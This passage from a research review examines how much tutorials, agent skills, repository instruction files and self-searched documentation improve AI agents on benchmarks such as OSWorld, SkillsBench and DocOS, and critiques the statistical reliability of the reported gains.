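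The largest gains in the study, 15 and 21 points, were on ScienceBoard. Their source is the least clear because ScienceBoard has no human-written tutorials for comparison.

### Turning web pages and videos into advice

Other researchers have also found that agents get little from tutorials in their original form. In *Retrieval-augmented GUI Agents with Generative Guidelines*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 2.6 million web tutorials and trained RAG-GUI, a model with 7 billion parameters, to read them on an agent's behalf. At each step, RAG-GUI receives the task, the current screen, the agent's earlier actions and a retrieved tutorial. If it judges the tutorial relevant, it writes brief advice for the agent.

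The researchers first trained RAG-GUI to imitate advice from GPT-4.1-mini. They then had it write several pieces of advice for each example and trained it on the ones that led an agent to the correct next action. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android phone tasks, for agents built on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Help | 7B agent | 72B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 35.0% |
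| Retrieved tutorials | 22.4% | 37.5% |
| Advice from a Qwen model without the special training | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Advice from RAG-GUI | 35.3% | 45.7% |

The retrieved tutorials barely helped the smaller agent. Most of the improvement came once a model, RAG-GUI, had been trained to turn them into advice for the current screen. But RAG-GUI's training data included correct actions from phone and web tasks, so it may have learned to give good advice from its own knowledge rather than from the tutorials. Giving it an irrelevant tutorial or none at all could have tested this, but Xu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include that test.

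Liu and colleagues also found that a tutorial's form affects how much it helps. They used a model to extract short demonstrations from YouTube tutorials, each with a goal, a list of actions and screenshots. An agent running on GPT-5 mini could consult the most relevant demonstration at every step. On the 211 OSWorld tasks for which they found videos, the demonstrations raised the agent's success rate from 46.8% to 50.3%. The rate was 46.7% with video transcripts instead, and 45.6% with demonstrations that had no screenshots.

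They also tried text tutorials that a search engine found on the web and condensed into one document. With these, success fell to 44.0%. Nobody had selected or tested the tutorials, so they are closer than those in Nguyen and colleagues' study to what an agent would find by searching for itself. The drop is about six tasks and could be partly chance, but it is a good reason not to expect gains of 10 or 20 points from an ordinary search.

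*GUIDE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gained more from YouTube videos. Its system uses subtitles to choose up to two videos for each task, because a title such as "Excel Tips" doesn't show whether anyone operates the software in the video. GPT-5.1 then compares successive frames to infer what the person did and why. The system uses this to produce a plan and descriptions of important buttons and other controls. It found at least one relevant video for 299 of 361 OSWorld tasks.

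Across all 361 tasks, an agent built on ByteDance's Seed-1.8 improved from 37.1% to 44.6%. The plans alone accounted for 6.8 of the 7.5 points, so knowing what to do mattered much more than knowing what the controls look like. For example, many image editors put contrast under the "Image" menu, but GIMP puts it under "Colors". One line of a plan is enough to keep an agent from following convention and opening the wrong menu.

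As with RAG-GUI, the raw material did not help by itself. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.0% when Xie and colleagues gave it the unprocessed lists of steps from the same videos, and 39.7% when they gave it the finished plans and descriptions. Its unaided score was 33.9%, but they took that figure from Qwen's technical report, so the conditions may have differed.

The most informative case is an agent in which GPT-5.2 chose the actions and GPT-5.1 interpreted the videos. With the videos, the agent's score rose from 50.2% to 54.7%, or by about 16 tasks. GPT-5.1 is the older model, so the gain is unlikely to come from a stronger planner's advice. On tasks involving several programs, however, the score fell from 40.3% to 37.1%.

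Xie and colleagues also report gains of 10.2 and 12.5 points on WindowsAgentArena, but these figures look unreliable. Each agent's success rate rises by almost the same proportion in all six task categories, about 21% for one agent and 39% for the other. Real results from groups of 10 to 45 tasks would vary far more. Most of the category scores without GUIDE also don't correspond to whole numbers of completed tasks, although nearly all those with GUIDE do. The scores without GUIDE therefore seem to have been calculated from an overall figure rather than measured separately, so the OSWorld results are safer to rely on.

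### Manuals for scientific software

In all of these systems except R-WoM and the web tutorials, a model prepared the instructions for a particular task. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Science CUA*, instead prepared theirs before seeing the test tasks. Their system reads a program's manual and writes two kinds of notes. Skills give the steps for a type of task, such as plotting a function in three dimensions, and references list commands, syntax and shortcuts. When a task arrives, the agent's model chooses up to three notes based on their names and descriptions.

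They tested this on the ScienceBoard benchmark after auditing it. They revised 37 tasks and removed one, mostly because of unclear instructions, wrong answers or checks that rejected valid solutions. Nguyen and colleagues used the original tasks, so some of the failures in their study may have come from these flaws. The success rates below are averages over the six programs, weighted equally.

| Model | No documentation | Manual in the input | Ordinary retrieval | ScienceCUA's notes |
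|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 15.9% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 38.8% | 42.0% | 40.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 57.2% |

The notes added 5.8 to 7.2 points, and the gain hardly depended on how strong the model was. For GPT-5.5, the gain equals 11 more tasks out of 168. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 when they timed how long the notes took to write, so it probably wrote the notes used in the test. If so, GPT-5.5 was following its own summary of the manual, and advice from a stronger model can't explain its improvement.

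These gains are much smaller than the 15 and 21 points that Qwen models gained from Gemini's tutorials on nearly the same tasks. The models differ, and an agent using ScienceCUA can choose the wrong notes, but the most obvious difference is that Gemini wrote each tutorial for a single task and could see the starting screen. That probably explains much of the gap, in which case the documentation itself would be worth closer to 6 points than to 20.

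One KAlgebra task shows why an agent may need more than one kind of information. The agent had five turns to load a script and calculate a result. With only the references, it spent all five turns looking for where to load the script. With only the skills, it loaded the script but left the calculation in symbolic form. With both, it finished the task. Across all six programs, skills alone raised Grok-4.6's score by 2.6 points, references alone by 3.2, and the two together by 7.2.

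The notes made no difference to GPT-5.5 on Lean or TeXstudio, where the tasks often depend on more than knowing how to operate the program. Lean tasks require specific proofs, which a general guide to the language rarely contains, and many of the TeXstudio tasks need information from other software.

Li and colleagues then improved the notes by running the agent on 108 new tasks. They looked for the cause of each failure and revised a note or added one from the manual. They kept a change only if the agent succeeded in a fresh attempt. Some of these changes corrected notes that described a different version of the software. With the improved notes, GPT-5.5 reached 65.8% and Grok-4.6 reached 54.6%.

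Practice thus added 8.7 and 9.9 points, more than the original notes had. However, the practice tasks involved the same types of operation as the test tasks. The researchers also didn't test practice without a manual, so the results don't show how much trial and error can achieve alone.

### Whether the strongest models still benefit

A tutorial would probably raise the best current models' scores on OSWorld by only a few points. Claude Fable 5 completes 86% of the tasks, so even perfect instructions couldn't add more than 14 points. Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 started from lower scores and made only small gains, which suggests the actual improvement would be much less than 14 points.

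Less familiar software leaves more room for improvement. GPT-5.5 failed nearly half of the corrected ScienceBoard tasks without documentation. The notes reduced those failures by about 12%, at least as large a proportional reduction as for any of the weaker models. The notes also helped in a more realistic setup, where GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent program, and could open any number of notes during the task. Its score there rose from 54.1% to 59.8%.

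Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.6, the newest leading models in these studies. The stronger models may have learned enough about the six programs to need fewer notes. Unaided success on KAlgebra rose from 18.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 46.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 58.1% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was tested on the corrected tasks. But with one of Gemini's tutorials, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 62.4% of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did without documentation.

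## Controlled tests in the terminal: supplying written skills

An agent in a terminal types commands and reads text, so it never has to find a button on the screen. Poor grounding therefore can't hide how much written instructions help, as it can in tests that supply tutorials for graphical software. Most of the terminal tests supply the instructions as skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and that other companies' agents can now read too.

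### How an agent opens a skill

A skill is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and then the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million published skills. Of the 767,000 they could download, 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone, and the median file had about 1,200 tokens.

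*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load skills on demand. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the full instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference documents only when it needs them. This is a form of retrieval in which the agent's own model picks from a list, without an embedding model or search engine. The agent can have many skills available while using little context, but it may not open a useful skill if the description is vague.

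Skills also differ from tools and plans. Under the definitions in *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool performs a single operation, such as a web search, and a plan usually serves one task. A skill gives steps that an agent can reuse and the conditions under which they apply.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench is the largest test so far. Its June 2026 version has 87 tasks in eight fields, and most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task runs in an isolated copy of a small computer system, and a script checks the result. The instructions never name a skill. Reviewers rejected skills that gave away a task's answer, for example by including its file names, its expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it.

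One task asks agents to create Excel pivot tables with a program, which is close to the problem of rarely used functions. Without skills, agents loaded the data correctly but rarely created the tables. In one run, OpenAI's Codex rearranged the data by hand instead. With a skill that explained the pivot-table steps in openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets, average success rose from 1.9% to 40.7%.

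Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and shows it the available skills. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. Average success was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. The table shows eight of the combinations.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills | Gain in points | Runs in which the agent opened a skill |
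|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 76.2% |
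| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 46.4% |

On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 had the highest scores without written skills and still gained 15.8 and 19.7 points with them. On OSWorld, the strongest model gained only 2.5 points from tutorials. SkillsBench is harder, so the models had more failures to fix. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions even when it opened them.

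However, the reviewers ran agents on the candidate tasks with and without skills, and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. They also took skills only from the top quarter of their own quality scale. The 16.6 points are therefore a fair estimate of what good skills add on tasks that call for them, but someone who installs an average skill for ordinary work should expect much less.

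Across all 18 combinations, agents opened a skill in about 73% of the runs that offered one. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skills is usually not the bottleneck. This is clearly true of GPT-5.5 in Codex but less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands. Gemini succeeded in 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill. This implies a success rate of about 34% when it was offered skills but opened none, the same as its score without skills. But it may have opened skills mainly when they suited the task, so opening them every time might not raise its success rate to 68.7%.

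### Natural science and software engineering

Skills raised the success rate by 28.8 points in natural science, from 42.0% to 70.8%, but by only 11.6 points in software engineering, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data, which includes a great deal about programming but less about specialized scientific procedures, so instructions help more in science.

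The explanation is plausible and would agree with the frequency studies, but it is an inference, because nobody counted how often the procedures appear in training text. The scores without skills don't support it, since the agents did slightly better in natural science than in software engineering. The scientific tasks may have been easier, or the skills supplied for them may have been better.

A few tasks also strongly affect these averages. Four of the 14 natural science tasks account for about 18 points of that field's 28.8-point average gain, and the other ten gained about 15 points on average. In software engineering, one task rose from 1.9% to 94.4% and accounts for half of the field's gain.

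In one of the four scientific tasks, agents must find which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs succeeded. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the functions that calculate it, 68.5% succeeded. Hydrology textbooks cover this method, so it was probably in the models' training data. The skill may have helped mostly by identifying which of several methods the models had already learned was right for this task. That would be a problem of recall, like the one Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia facts, rather than a gap in training.

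Some skills also supply more than knowledge. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that useful skills often included a working script or described the exact file format that the checking script inspects. An agent that runs a supplied script doesn't need to know the procedure, and one that knows the expected format can avoid failing because of formatting alone. Both help users, but the resulting gains are weak evidence of how well agents learn a procedure from written steps.

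### Length and number

Short skills did much better than long ones, and tasks with four or more skills gained less than tasks with fewer.

| Skills supplied | Tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Compact (shortest quarter) | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard (next quarter) | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Exhaustive (longest 5%) | 5 | 0.7 |
| One skill | 23 | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 19.0 |
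| Four or more skills | 21 | 10.1 |

These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't show that shortening a skill would make it more useful. Skill authors may write more for complicated tasks, and only five tasks had exhaustive documentation. The setup may also have penalized length. Li and colleagues list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, with the oldest text dropped first, so a long document could have pushed out other text the agent needed.

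Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks at different levels of detail, from general principles to checklists. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.3% of runs without skills, 67.3% with the original skills and 58.0% to 62.0% with the rewritten ones. Checklists scored 0.7 points higher than principles for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Adding a worked example raised scores by about a point. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so the level of detail may still matter somewhat, but having the right skill clearly mattered more.

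The smaller gain with four or more skills may be partly due to a lack of guidance on how to combine them. Cheng and colleagues gave agents the same skills but varied this guidance. On tasks with five or six skills, success was 3 to 12 points higher with an outline showing which files each step needs and produces than with a list of stages.

### Instructions that get in the way

Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. One of the two largest losses was 7.4 percentage points, on a task about scheduling blocks of exams. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill and concluded that its generic recipe had kept agents from writing and debugging a direct solution, which would have worked better. The skill included no guidance on when its recipe was unsuitable. But each task had only 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so 7.4 points is a difference of four successes.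 With 87 tasks, some losses of this size could easily be due to chance.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to add four automated workflows to a GitHub project, in a folder named `ci/`. Without a skill, it put the files in the right place and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of workflow, and the template's first line gave the location as `.github/workflows/`. With the skill, the agent copied that location along with everything else, and 14 of the 16 checks failed. It made the same mistake on two other tasks with this skill. The skill was accurate, since `.github/workflows/` is the usual location on GitHub, but the agent went wrong by following it over the user's explicit request.

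The effect of a skill also depends on the model and harness using it. Cheng and colleagues ran all 87 SkillsBench tasks on nine such combinations, and on 37% of the tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. In Han and colleagues' tests, a skill about Vitest, a program for testing code, raised one combination's score by 41 points because it led the agent to install the missing software and run the tests. The other three combinations nearly always did this anyway, and the skill did not consistently help them.

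### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could write good skills from what they already know. If they could, nobody would need to collect skills. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but was told not to solve it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills.

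Success fell below the level without skills for all three. Claude Code lost 8.1 points, Codex 11.3 and Gemini CLI 11.5. From a close reading of a few runs, most of them picked for their extreme results, Li and colleagues found three causes:

- The second session often ignored the skills. In 10 of 12 runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them.
- Writing used up time. In one Claude Code run, the first session had already produced the correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder, because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.
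- Some skills were confidently wrong. One told the agent to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimeters, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-selected skill for this task warned against that very assumption.

The maintainers later changed the check in the third example to accept the millimeter interpretation as well, so that example is less clear than it looks. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as one that has none, so ignored skills alone cannot explain the drop for Codex and Gemini CLI, which remains partly unexplained.

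The February version of SkillsBench reported a much smaller loss from self-written skills than the June version, 1.3 points according to Jiang and colleagues, and almost the same gain from human-selected skills, 16.2 points. The tasks and models changed between versions, so the larger loss in June isn't good evidence that models have become worse at writing instructions. Neither version found a benefit from self-written skills. Gemini's tutorials for graphical software did help other agents, but Gemini had searched the web before writing them. An agent that writes a skill from memory adds little that it couldn't have used while doing the task.

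### Repository instruction files

Programmers also often instruct agents by putting a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder, with notes on how the code is organized, how to test it and which conventions to follow. The agent usually receives the whole file at the start of every task, whether or not it is relevant. This generally distinguishes these files from skills, but some harnesses, such as OpenCode, load additional files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

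These files have much less effect than SkillsBench's skills. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files written by a model lowered average success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4%, which could be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

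The agents read and followed the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the higher costs. But summaries of the project's structure didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because an agent can learn the structure by looking through the project.

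Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared giving the agent no context file, always loading the file, and letting the agent open a set of notes on demand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs, respectively, and GPT-5.5 in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks, the study would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time. The near misses that Khatri examined are more informative. In those runs, agents wrote faulty code or chose the wrong design, but they weren't missing any fact that the file could have supplied.

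Some files may save time without raising success. One project's AGENTS.md included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and took about a quarter less time with the file, although this comes from only five tasks. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files shortened runs and reduced the amount of text agents wrote.

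Loading on demand probably doesn't explain why SkillsBench differs, since Khatri's agents gained nothing from notes they could open when needed. Han and colleagues tested actual skills, 98 of them from public collections, and loaded each one in full at the start. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly and two did harm, but with 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results.

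This result is striking because a model had written the tasks and checks from the skills, which should have favored the skills. The best skill was about using Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 without it, and the share of checks passed rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. Most of the other skills apparently covered things agents already did.

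What the agent lacks at the start therefore seems to matter more than the format. SkillsBench's reviewers kept tasks that agents usually failed without help and paired them with useful skills. The repository studies used ordinary changes to Python projects, where the code already contains much of what the instructions describe. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that Python's wide coverage in training data may also have made the files redundant, and suggest repeating the test with less common languages. SkillsBench is probably the closer comparison for an agent facing a rare function.

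### Irrelevant text of equal length

SkillsBench compares agents that have skills with agents without them. A skill also makes the input longer and may prompt an agent to work more carefully, so part of the gain could come from having any plausible document. To rule this out, a study would give some agents irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this control, and Xu and Wu didn't include one either.

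Two smaller studies did, though they used models that answered in one attempt instead of working as agents. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested older models such as GPT-4o on 56 data-analysis tasks. The models passed 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with a model-written skill about data analysis and 66.9% with an equally long one about setting up office supplies. None of the differences was significant. Huang didn't test expert-written skills, so the study can't show whether good ones would have helped on these tasks.

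*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on about 2,000 programming and data tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% unaided, 83% with three skills from a keyword search and 84% with three irrelevant ones. The extra text, whatever its topic, seems to have distracted the model.

The result was different when the models couldn't have known the answer. Sha and colleagues wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an invented rule, such as an unusual way of calculating a checksum. Four models solved none of the tasks without help or with irrelevant skills, but 72% to 100% with the skill that stated the rule. The design nearly guarantees this gap, but the result does show that models can apply an arbitrary detail once they have it. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports that, on logic and mathematics problems, renaming a skill changed little, but replacing its instructions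 while keeping its name removed the largest gains.

In these studies, irrelevant text left scores unchanged or lowered them slightly. It would therefore be unlikely to produce most of the gain on SkillsBench, and certainly not the rise from 1.9% to 68.5% on the flood task. If irrelevant text also slightly lowered the scores of full agents, the comparison with no skills would slightly understate the value of the content.

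A control text meant to have no effect must come from an unrelated activity, as Huang's office supplies did. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a skill containing the rules of a news style guide and used general advice on news writing as the control. The advice included none of the tested rules, yet a Nemotron model followed one of them in 15 of 43 texts with the advice and in 1 without it. The advice had apparently reminded the model of a rule it already knew. Li and colleagues also suggest comparing skills with ordinary documentation, which is closer to what an agent finds when it has to search for itself.

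## End-to-end tests: agents that must find the documentation themselves

In everyday use, nobody checks in advance that an agent has the right instructions. The agent has to write a query, choose a page, pick out the part that applies and then carry out the steps. An end-to-end test covers this whole sequence, so it comes closest to measuring how much documentation helps an agent working alone. It also makes failures harder to explain, because the task ends up unfinished whichever stage went wrong.

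### How DocOS scores a search

Liu and colleagues designed DocOS, the benchmark with the PyCharm example, for this purpose. It has 817 tasks in 20 applications, though PyCharm, IntelliJ IDEA, Blender and Postman account for 78% of them. An agent first has 15 steps in a web browser to find the official page for its task. It then has 50 steps to do the task in the application.

The benchmark has three measures. Target URL inclusion is the share of tasks in which the expected page's address appears within the address where the agent's search ended. Requiring inclusion instead of an exact match allows for tracking codes that websites add to the end. Hierarchical path progress gives partial credit. It splits each address at the slashes and compares the segments from the left:

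$$\text{HPP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{matching segments before the first difference}}{\text{segments in the expected address}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. Suppose the expected page is `www.jetbrains.com/help/pycharm/extract-method.html`. If the site's name counts as a segment, any other page of the PyCharm manual scores 3 out of 4. The third measure, the task completion rate, is the share of tasks that the agent finishes.

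Liu and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three conditions: without documents, after the agent searched for documents itself, and with an oracle document (the correct instructions, supplied in advance). The table shows percentages of tasks.

| Model | Reached the expected page | Completed without documents | Completed after own search | Completed with oracle document |
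|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.23 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 4.83 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.48 | 16.70 | 17.31 | 17.98 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.89 | 10.18 | 10.96 | 12.04 |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.00 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.54 | 5.27 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.23 | 4.01 | 4.23 | 4.44 |

Five of the six models almost never reached the expected page. One of them, UI-TARS, still averaged 0.56 on path progress, so it usually reached the right website but stopped on the wrong page. The sixth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a similar average of 0.52 because it found the expected page more often. If each successful search scored 1, its other searches averaged only about 0.17, which suggests that most of them didn't end on the right website.

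Some of the misses may be errors in the benchmark. At least two of the examples that Liu and colleagues print have the wrong expected page. In one, the task is about snapping images into place in Blender's video editor. The agent ended on a manual page about exactly that, but the expected page is about a filter called Sun Beams. In the other, the task is in IntelliJ IDEA, but the expected page is from the manual for Godot, a program for making games. The gap between the models is also smaller on a second measure, which compares the meaning of the retrieved and expected texts. MAI-UI scores 32.19 and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 37.88, although their page-finding rates are 3% and 42%.

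### Gains of less than one point

Searching raised completion by 0.04 to 0.78 percentage points, and oracle documents added a further 0.15 to 1.08 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain from searching confirms that documents are important. They mostly cite relative gains, which look larger. MAI-UI's gain of 0.78 points, for example, is a relative gain of 7.66%.

For five of the models, the first comparison provides little evidence about the value of documents, because the agents rarely found the right one. UI-TARS reached the expected page in 2.48% of tasks and gained 0.61 points. If those pages produced the whole gain, they turned failure into success in about one in four of the tasks where the agent found them. But supplying the correct instructions for every task added only a further 0.67 points, or fewer than one success for every hundred tasks in which the agent had missed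 the page. There is no obvious reason a document would help so much more when the agent finds it unaided. The first gain more likely came from other pages of the same manual, from the extra planning that the search phase allowed, or from chance.

A better comparison is between oracle documents and no documents, where the gains range from 0.19 points for Aguvis to 1.86 for MAI-UI.

Even these may be mostly noise. One task out of 817 equals 0.12 points, so the smallest gain in the first comparison, 0.04 points, is a third of a task. A difference that small is possible only if Liu and colleagues averaged several runs or compared different sets of tasks.

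Some evidence suggests that the rates were calculated on different sets of tasks. UI-TARS completed 30.86% of easy tasks, 17.32% of medium ones and 13.08% of hard ones. With the published number of tasks at each level, its average would be 20.4%, not the reported 17.31%. For four of the models, including UI-TARS, the completion rates after searching are consistent with whole numbers of successes in a set of 520 tasks, half of them hard. Qwen3-VL-8B's page-finding rate is consistent with 345 successes out of all 817 tasks. The completion rates without documents fit neither total, which could happen if they are averages.

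For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran each of their agents three times on 360 OSWorld tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 2.7 points for agents without a judge. Scores should vary less on DocOS, which has more tasks and much lower success rates, but the variation is probably still as large as most of the gains. However, all six models improved in both comparisons. If documents made no difference, all six would improve together in only about one comparison in 64. Documents most likely helped these agents slightly, but much too little to show that agents need them. Other researchers may have trouble checking these results, because Nguyen and colleagues say that DocOS isn't publicly available, although the DocOS paper links to a repository.

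Liu and colleagues' analysis of task length is also inconsistent with their main results. They report that, with documents, almost all models' success fell to nearly zero on tasks with more than four steps. Yet UI-TARS and MAI-UI completed 13.08% and 10.00% of the hard tasks, which have at least eight steps. In the same analysis, most models scored near 100% on one-step tasks with documents and often near 0% without them. Such a large difference would fit an overall gain of less than a point only if DocOS had no more than about six one-step tasks.

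### Why the right instructions helped so little

In the tests that supplied tutorials for graphical software, the gains reached 21 points. The small size of the DocOS models can't be the main reason their gains were lower, because both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B. A tutorial raised its success on OSWorld by 11.1 points, but an oracle document raised its success on DocOS by only 0.43 points. Liu and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter version, which reached the expected page in 45.66% of tasks and completed 6.21%. Both rates were only slightly higher than the smaller model's.

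Clicking is a more likely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues left the clicking to a separate grounding model, so Qwen3-VL-8B only had to describe each action in words. In DocOS, the agent had to place its own clicks. The results for the other models fit this explanation. UI-TARS, which other researchers use as a grounding model, completed the most tasks, although it hardly ever found the page. Qwen3-VL-8B found by far the most pages but came fifth out of six in completion. Its unaided success rate was 4%, against 34.5% on OSWorld, so it may also have had some basic difficulty with the test setup that no document could fix.

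The effect of task length also suggests that the agents had broad difficulties. Easy tasks average 3.13 steps and hard ones 11.56. If UI-TARS failed only through occasional independent mistakes, its 30.86% success rate on easy tasks would imply about 1.3% on hard ones, but its actual rate was ten times higher. Many failures therefore seem to depend on the particular task or program rather than on mistakes accumulating over more steps. For example, an agent that can't control Blender's 3D view will fail at Blender tasks even if it has the manual.

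The instructions also differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a model tailored most of the tutorials to one task and its starting screen, whereas official documentation has to serve everyone who might use a feature.

Many DocOS requests also outline the procedure, so even an agent without documents has rough instructions, and a document has little to add. One request asks the agent to create an armature, the skeleton used to animate a figure, "by clearing the scene, centering the 3D cursor, switching to Front view", and then lists the remaining steps. Requests that stated only the goal would test more fairly what the documentation contributes.

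Stronger agents also have trouble once they have found what they need. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) asked leading agents to gather information in a browser and turn it into a document, presentation or spreadsheet. The agents still struggled to use tools, understand what was on the screen and reason through long tasks.

### What went wrong in individual runs

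Liu and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs and sorted the problems by type, without giving counts. The most prominent problem in the search phase was that agents stopped at the wrong section. They often reached the official website but stayed on a page only loosely related to the task. This is the same difficulty as telling apart the two JetBrains sections on templates, but here the agent has a whole website to search and only 15 steps.

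Some agents relied on unofficial sources. When asked about Blender's Hook modifier, which makes one object deform another, an agent ended up at a tutorial for Blender 3.1 on a marketplace for 3D models. Liu and colleagues object that such pages often leave out steps. This concern is fair, but DocOS counts every unofficial page as a miss, even if its instructions are correct. Unofficial sources can be useful, as tested web tutorials were for agents in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

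Other agents started the task without searching, for example with Blender's Knife Project tool, which cuts one object with the outline of another. Skipping the search is a mistake only if the agent doesn't already know the steps, and whether agents can tell if they know them is a separate question.

In the second phase, some agents had the right instructions but didn't carry them out. The example Liu and colleagues give isn't very convincing, though. The task was to create a folder in PyCharm and mark it as the place for test code. The agent created the folder and chose the correct menu command. The job looks finished, but the run counts as a failure because the agent didn't confirm that the folder's icon had changed.

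The last problem was working in the wrong mode or context, such as trying to edit a Blender object without entering Edit Mode. The paper's example comes from Zotero, a reference manager. The agent was instructed to add a second line for a book's editor, below the author's. Instead, it relabeled the author as the editor, which left the entry without an author. It had found the right control but misunderstood the step's purpose.

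These verdicts come from a language model prompted to count the reference steps that the agent "clearly completed or was very close to completing". This gives credit for nearly finished steps but could penalize an agent that reaches the same result another way. Some reference steps are also odd things to require in a test. For example, a task about recording network traffic for Grafana, a program for monitoring data, ends with uploading the file to a support ticket, which the agent may not have. OSWorld avoids these problems by checking the final state.

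### Searching only when stuck

DocOS tells every agent to search before starting the task. Two other systems let the agent look for instructions during the task, and their reported gains are larger with stronger models.

In *OS-Symphony* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a second component reviews the agent's progress and can report that the agent lacks a tutorial, for example when it keeps repeating the same actions. The agent then writes a "how to" question. A searcher receives the question and the current screenshot, and browses the web in a separate virtual environment, which leaves the original task unchanged. The searcher can click, type and scroll, and the system encourages it to compare several pages. If it finds something relevant, it writes a step-by-step tutorial that remains in the agent's input. Otherwise it reports failure, and the agent continues without a tutorial.

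Han, Tu and colleagues built a simpler searcher for their system, VLAA-GUI (*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, 2026). The searcher sends the question to one of Google's Gemini Pro models, which searches the web and returns a short written tutorial. Both teams measured success with and without their searchers.

| Agent and benchmark | Step limit | No search | Search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
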